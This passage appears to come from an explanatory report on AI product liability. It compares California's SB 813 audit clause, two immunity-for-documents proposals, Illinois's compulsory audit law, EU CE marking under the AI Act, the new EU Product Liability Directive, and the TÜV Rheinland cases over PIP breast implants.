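Under the clause, "the fact that an audit has been performed" is relevant whether or not the product passed, so either side can use it. The clause covers any suit alleging that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm, not only negligence claims. The Pennsylvania judge excluded the scaffold maker's standards as irrelevant, but a California judge would find it hard to do the same with a qualifying audit. The judge could still exclude the audit if the danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighed its value as evidence.

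Late changes to the wording may help vendors. In July the clause covered an audit "performed on the system or model" under a standard the state had published. The signed law drops the words "on the system or model" and refers to a standard "identified under this chapter". A developer could now argue that an audit of its company-wide procedures qualifies, even if the auditor never examined the product that caused the harm. A claimant could still argue to the jury that such an audit proves little.

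The larger problem is that nobody knows which standards count as identified. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Oracle and Workday, pointed out in its letter *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026) that the bill didn't specify who identifies a standard or how. The letter addressed the August 24 text, but the signed law has the same gap.

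The agency must "identify and consider" existing standards when it decides which auditors qualify. If it lists ISO/IEC 42001, a vendor might claim that its certification audit now has special status in court. A claimant could answer that the agency identified the standard for choosing auditors, not for judging products. Even if the vendor won that argument, it would gain little, because most judges would probably have admitted the audit anyway.

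According to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the agency has another year to publish its criteria. A vendor that goes to trial in 2027 may have no identified standard to cite and would have to rely on the ordinary rules of evidence.

The Business Software Alliance also warned that companies could end up buying a supposedly voluntary audit to protect themselves. It wanted the law to bar claimants from establishing negligence by the lack of an audit alone. The signed law protects companies only from liability "solely" for failing to comply with a standard, so a claimant could still cite the missing audit along with other evidence.

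Some pressure to get audited might lead a careless vendor to find a fault before a customer does. But a vendor that wants an audit mainly to show a jury has a reason to choose a narrow one that will find little. The trade group also objects that the law sets no minimum experience for verifiers and doesn't require anyone to validate their methods independently. Much therefore depends on the criteria the agency writes. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly designed outside assessment system could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

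Descriptions of the earlier versions still circulate. The law firm Pillsbury described the 2025 bill as a "certification shield", which was accurate at the time. GovBuddy's summary still describes the abandoned commission, just above the text of the signed law. A vendor that tells customers SB 813 shields certified products is describing an earlier version that never became law.

### Two proposals to trade documents for immunity

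SB 813 at least required an outside certifier in exchange for immunity. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, and a federal bill, the RISE Act, would have given immunity to developers that published certain documents.

The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois SB 3444) covers developers of frontier models, defined as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. A critical harm is death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

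To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report summarizing its risk assessments. It could redact trade secrets. The protocol had to explain whether and how the developer used outside evaluators, but the developer did not have to use any. It could instead agree to be bound by certain EU safety requirements, or give a federal agency access to its models for testing. If it reasonably foresaw no material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated, it did not need to publish new documents.

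Under these thresholds, if a developer's carelessness let an AI agent seriously injure 99 people, they could have sued under ordinary law, but if it injured 100, the developer might have owed them nothing. One argument for the thresholds is that only a huge disaster threatens to bankrupt a large developer. The SAFETY Act rests on a similar concern, but it requires sellers to carry insurance so that victims can recover something. SB 3444 did not require insurance.

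Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the RISE Act in June 2025 to cover AI that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use when serving clients. A developer would have been immune from suits over the AI's errors if it published and updated documents describing the model's design, intended uses and known failures. The immunity would not have covered recklessness or willful misconduct. Professionals would have remained responsible for their own work, so an injured patient could still have sued the doctor.

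| | SB 813, March 2025 | Illinois SB 3444 | RISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Injury and property damage | Only the largest disasters | Errors in AI that professionals use |
| Price of immunity | A private certificate | A published protocol and report, or a substitute | Published technical documents |
| Outside check required | Yes | No | No |
| Reckless developers protected | Yes | No | No |
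| Outcome | Immunity removed | Apparently not enacted | Apparently not enacted |

The RISE Act's documents would probably have been the most useful to a buyer, because a hospital could read about a known failure before using the software. But that benefit doesn't depend on immunity. Colorado's new law requires vendors to describe their products' known limitations without giving them immunity in exchange.

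### Illinois made audits compulsory

In July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed a different Illinois bill, SB 315, now called the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The bill that the legislature passed covers large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They must publish a plan for preventing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year.

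The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied with the act, describe any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can read the full report, and the developer must publish a high-level summary.

The act does not appear to shield developers that pass an audit from liability. The California committee's detailed description lists no immunity, presumption or defense for audited companies, and Fox-Sowell reports none in the signed version. If the act offers no such protection, ordinary liability rules apply, and the audit report could help either side in court.

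Fathom originally assumed that companies would let outsiders check their work only if the state offered them immunity. Illinois instead required audits of the largest developers through SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic both supported. The case for a reward is stronger for smaller vendors that the act doesn't cover, such as the forklift software company, which might otherwise skip an audit to save money.

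## CE marking and the new European product liability law

Illinois requires audits only of the largest AI developers. The European Union will require checks on a much wider range of products, from hiring software to medical scanners, and vendors will put a CE mark on those that pass, as makers of toys and lifts already do. The mark lets a vendor sell throughout the EU but doesn't protect it from injury claims. Under a new product liability law that applies from December 9, 2026, breaking a safety rule counts heavily against a vendor, but obeying every rule is ordinarily only evidence in its favor.

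### How an AI system gets its mark

The AI Act, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), lists "high-risk" uses of AI, such as choosing job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. It also covers AI that keeps a regulated product safe, like the software behind a lift's emergency brake, if the law on that product already requires an outside check. The act calls the company that develops a system, or sells it under its own name, the provider. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must:

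- assess and reduce its risks, and keep doing so after the sale
- use suitable data for training and testing
- write technical documentation and instructions
- build in automatic logging
- make it possible for people to oversee the system
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

The act sets no general pass mark for accuracy, but the instructions must state the system's accuracy and the metrics behind the figure.

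Most providers will assess their own systems. They check their quality management and documentation against the act, sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark, which can be digital for software. Some systems need a notified body, an outside certifier approved by a member state. The table combines the routes in the European Commission's *Article 43* with the dates and changes in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July.

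| AI system | Who assesses it | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, credit, education and most other listed uses | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider or a notified body if the provider fully applies official standards, otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in medical devices, lifts and other regulated products | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body | August 2, 2028 |
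| AI in machinery, such as forklifts | Whoever the machinery rules require | AI requirements due by August 2, 2028 |

If Workday puts a CE mark on a screening tool, that is Workday's own statement that the tool complies. The Commission can extend outside checks to hiring and the other listed uses, but it must consider whether there are enough notified bodies to do the work.

If a notified body took part in the assessment, its identification number follows the CE mark. Buyers have reason to look for the number, because a notified body can examine an AI system's training and test data and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate.

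The forklift company from the earlier examples falls under the last row. The July amendments moved machinery out of the AI Act's main regime, and the Commission must now write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules. The company will still need a CE mark, but under the machinery rules instead of the AI Act.

### Missing standards and later deadlines

"Appropriate" accuracy is hard to prove without a standard that defines it. The Commission asks European standards organizations to write harmonised standards, and publishes references to them in the EU's Official Journal. A system that meets one of these standards gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume it satisfies the legal requirements the standard covers. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't give a vendor this presumption, because the Commission hasn't published a reference to that standard for the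 AI Act.

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply on August 2, 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, citing delays in the standards and in setting up national authorities. It is unclear whether the Commission has published any harmonised standards for high-risk AI since then. Without them, or substitute specifications from the Commission, a provider of face recognition software can't choose to assess its own product. Some makers of regulated products will face a similar problem. Where the law on their product lets them avoid an outside check by following standards, they can use that option only if they also apply standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements.

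Many products will legally lack an AI Act mark for years. If a provider launches a hiring tool in November 2027, it can keep selling copies without the mark until it significantly changes the design. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if they change nothing. An unmarked system may still be legal in 2029, so a buyer should ask when the vendor launched it and what has changed since.

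A CE-marked system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For a system that keeps learning, changes that the provider defined in advance and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial. This resembles the FDA's change control plans, although most providers of listed systems will approve their own plans.

### What the presumption does

Suppose a credit-scoring company fully applies a harmonised standard on accuracy. A national regulator that doubts the system then has to show where it falls short of the law, which is harder than asking the company to prove that it complies. This matters because a provider that breaks its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller companies.

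Even against regulators, the protection covers only the requirements that the standard addresses, and they can rebut it. They can also order a company to fix or withdraw a system that complies with the act but still endangers people.

The presumption does not bind a court hearing an injury claim. It concerns conformity with the AI Act, which gives injured people no right to damages. The court has to decide whether the product was as safe as the public is entitled to expect, and a product can meet every written requirement and still fail that test.

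### Strict liability for software

The European Union's new product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", which left products launched on December 9 under neither the old law nor the new one. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May.

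The final text of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it online, and its preamble expressly mentions AI systems. The directive excludes free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially. But a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

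The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. Liability is strict, so a certificate showing that the vendor took care is no defense in itself. It could even hurt the vendor, because the court considers how the vendor presented the product when deciding whether it is defective. Advertising certified braking, for example, may raise the level of safety that the public is entitled to expect.

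The company that developed the product and any company that sells it under its own brand are both liable. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that this applies to businesses that sell AI agents under their own names, though only for harm such as injury, not lost money. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorized representative.

A manufacturer can ordinarily escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the sale. It can't use this defense if the defect came from software under its control, including a bad update or the lack of an update needed for safety. A company also remains liable for harm from unexpected behavior that its product learned. If an update substantially modifies an old product, the result counts as a new product, so an update in 2027 could bring software from 2025 under the new rules.

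### What the injured person must prove

An injured person rarely has the test results. If the claim is plausible, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, but only what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets and require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. If the company fails to disclose this evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.

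These rules might not have forced Workday to reveal its bias tests, even in a case the directive covered. Under the preamble, courts should protect confidential legal communications, so a European vendor might also try to keep tests confidential by conducting them through its lawyers.

A court also presumes a defect in three other situations:

- The product broke a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
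- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use.
- The claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect, even after disclosure, and shows that a defect is likely.

The last rule could matter most for AI. In the preamble, machine learning is an example of complexity, and claimants don't have to describe an AI system's inner workings to show that proof is too difficult. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

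The law has no matching presumption in favor of a company that follows the rules. Compliance gives the company a complete defense only if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. Suppose a law required warehouse trucks to cut their motors whenever they lost their network connection, and a truck rolled down a ramp as a result. The manufacturer could use this defense. It probably couldn't if the requirement came from a harmonised standard, since such standards are voluntary and the manufacturer could have chosen a safer design.

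A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time. Member states may remove this defense under certain conditions.

Under the directive, neither a contract nor national law can limit or exclude a company's liability to the injured person. If a patient accepts an app's terms and a defect in the app then injures them, a liability cap in those terms has no effect. A member state also couldn't copy SB 813's original immunity or the preemption that protects makers of some American medical devices.

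Most providers of high-risk AI will assess their own compliance, so if the CE mark gave immunity, a company could grant immunity to itself. American device makers with premarket approval, by contrast, can point to a federal agency that reviewed their evidence. Manufacturers could still fairly object that they pay to comply with detailed safety rules and get little legal protection in return.

### Who can claim

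Only individuals, not companies, can claim for their own losses under the directive, though an insurer that has paid an injured person may be able to take over that person's claim. The forklift accident from the first section, moved to a warehouse in Rotterdam, shows how this rule divides the losses.

| Loss | Can anyone recover it under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The worker's medical bills and lost wages | Yes |
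| The worker's pain | Yes, if national law compensates it |
| The worker's own phone, used for work and private calls | Yes |
| Private photographs on the phone | Yes, if restoring them costs money |
| The logistics firm's shelving | No, because the firm uses it only for business |
| The defective forklift | No |
| The firm's lost income while the warehouse was closed | No |

The new law covers the first €500 of property damage, which the old law excluded (Januschewsky, 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). A victim generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation ordinarily ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

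A business buyer usually has to rely on its contract instead. The firm whose rebooking agent caused a $5 million loss would have no claim under the directive, because it lost only money. The directive doesn't affect the liability cap in that firm's contract.

Discrimination and privacy violations don't by themselves give rise to a claim under the Product Liability Directive, so a European applicant in Derek Mobley's position would have to sue under another law. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier to prove claims based on a company's fault, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament.

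Lawmakers disagree about whether to revive such rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes a Green member: "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is a little unfair, because the new directive already covers physical injuries caused by AI. The stronger argument for more legislation concerns people who lose a job or their savings because of AI.

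### How far the member states have got

The new product liability law is a directive, so member states must change their own laws to implement it by December 9, 2026. Austria will probably miss the deadline. Januschewsky reports that the public could comment on a draft law until November 12, but that the government had not sent a bill to parliament by December 4. It is unclear how many of the other 26 countries have finished.

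The delay matters because a person generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. Until Austria passes its law, someone injured there by a new AI product would have to sue under the old national rules. Judges should interpret those rules in line with the directive where possible, but they may not be able to read a new duty to disclose into them.

### One accident, with and without the mark

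Suppose the forklift company launches a new braking program in the Netherlands in 2029, after the AI requirements have become part of the machinery rules. A forklift stops too late on a wet floor and crushes a worker's foot. The worker sues the company for €80,000.

**With the mark.** The company has a complete technical file and followed a harmonised standard. In the standard's test, its truck stopped within three metres on dry concrete. The worker can't show that the company broke a safety rule, so the court doesn't presume on that ground that the truck was defective. But the court orders the company to disclose its other tests, which show that the truck needed six metres to stop on a wet floor.

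The worker can now argue that warehouse floors often get wet and that people are entitled to expect a truck to stop safely on them. If the court agrees, the company owes the full €80,000, however carefully it followed the standard. If the tests had shown good braking on wet floors, those measurements, rather than the CE mark, would have given the company a strong defense. The court could reduce the award if the worker carelessly stepped in front of the truck.

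If the company skipped the assessment and sold the truck without a CE mark, that alone may not be enough for the worker to win. The presumption requires a breach of a safety rule intended to prevent this kind of injury, and a court might treat the marking requirement as an administrative formality. If the truck met every technical requirement, the worker would be in much the same position as before, although a regulator could penalize the company.

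The worker's lawyer therefore looks for a requirement that the truck itself failed to meet, and finds that the program keeps no logs. The directive's preamble gives missing logging as an example of a breach that leads to a presumption of defect, so the court presumes that the program was defective. If the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury, the company would probably lose, because it would have to disprove both points without any record of what the truck did before the accident.

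In both versions, the logistics firm must try to recover its lost income under its contract. The mark doesn't change what the worker can collect either. But preparing properly for the mark would have given the company the logs and test results it needed for its defense.

### TÜV Rheinland and the PIP implants

If the manufacturer is bankrupt, an injured person may try to sue the certifier. The best-known European example concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants. TÜV Rheinland, a German certifier, audited PIP's quality system so that PIP could put the CE mark on its implants. In 2010 the French authorities established that PIP had used industrial silicone that did not meet quality standards.

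Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent by then, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, according to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017). The court's full ruling, *Elisabeth Schmitt contre TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), records that TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. It never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Schmitt argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP wasn't using the approved silicone.

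The EU court held that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take the necessary steps to find out (Scottish Legal News, *Quality auditors of medical devices under no general obligation to ensure conformity*). The court also held that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients. Palmer and Campbell (2017), in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH*, emphasize that the court left national courts to decide whether a careless certifier owed patients compensation.

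National courts reached different conclusions. In June 2017, Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected Schmitt's claim because TÜV Rheinland had seen no sign that anything was wrong. In another PIP case in 2020, the same court accepted that a notified body could be liable to patients under German law and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, the highest civil court overturned a ruling in TÜV Rheinland's favor in 2018, and the Paris appeals court found the certifier negligent in May 2021. It is unclear whether all the French claims have since ended.

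TÜV Rheinland's main defense was that PIP had deceived it. This is a serious defense, because a French court convicted PIP's founder of fraud in 2013, and an auditor who announces a visit can't easily find what a company has hidden. But fraud is one of the reasons for having an outside auditor, and an auditor could have compared the silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold without much technical skill.

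The new liability directive would not have settled the dispute, because it doesn't make certifiers liable. Victims still have to sue them under national law, usually for negligence, much as Americans do. The directive allows but doesn't require member states to set up compensation schemes for cases in which the liable companies are insolvent.

For AI, the most useful part of *Schmitt* may be the notified body's duty to act on evidence. Suppose a hospital finds that its CE-marked stroke software has missed several obvious strokes. If it writes to the notified body as well as the vendor, the notified body can no longer claim that it had no warning. Any patient injured later would have a better case against the notified body if a court applied the same reasoning to the newer laws. Self-assessed AI, such as most hiring software, has no notified body to warn or sue.

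After the PIP scandal, the EU made unannounced audits compulsory for many medical devices. In July 2026, TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a press release from an association of German certifiers, warned that a Commission reform would largely abolish them. In December, TÜV-Verband added that exemptions from the AI Act in the same reform could create new risks for patients. The association's members earn money from these audits, so they have an interest in keeping them. But TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP without discovering the industrial silicone, which is a good argument for keeping some audits unannounced.
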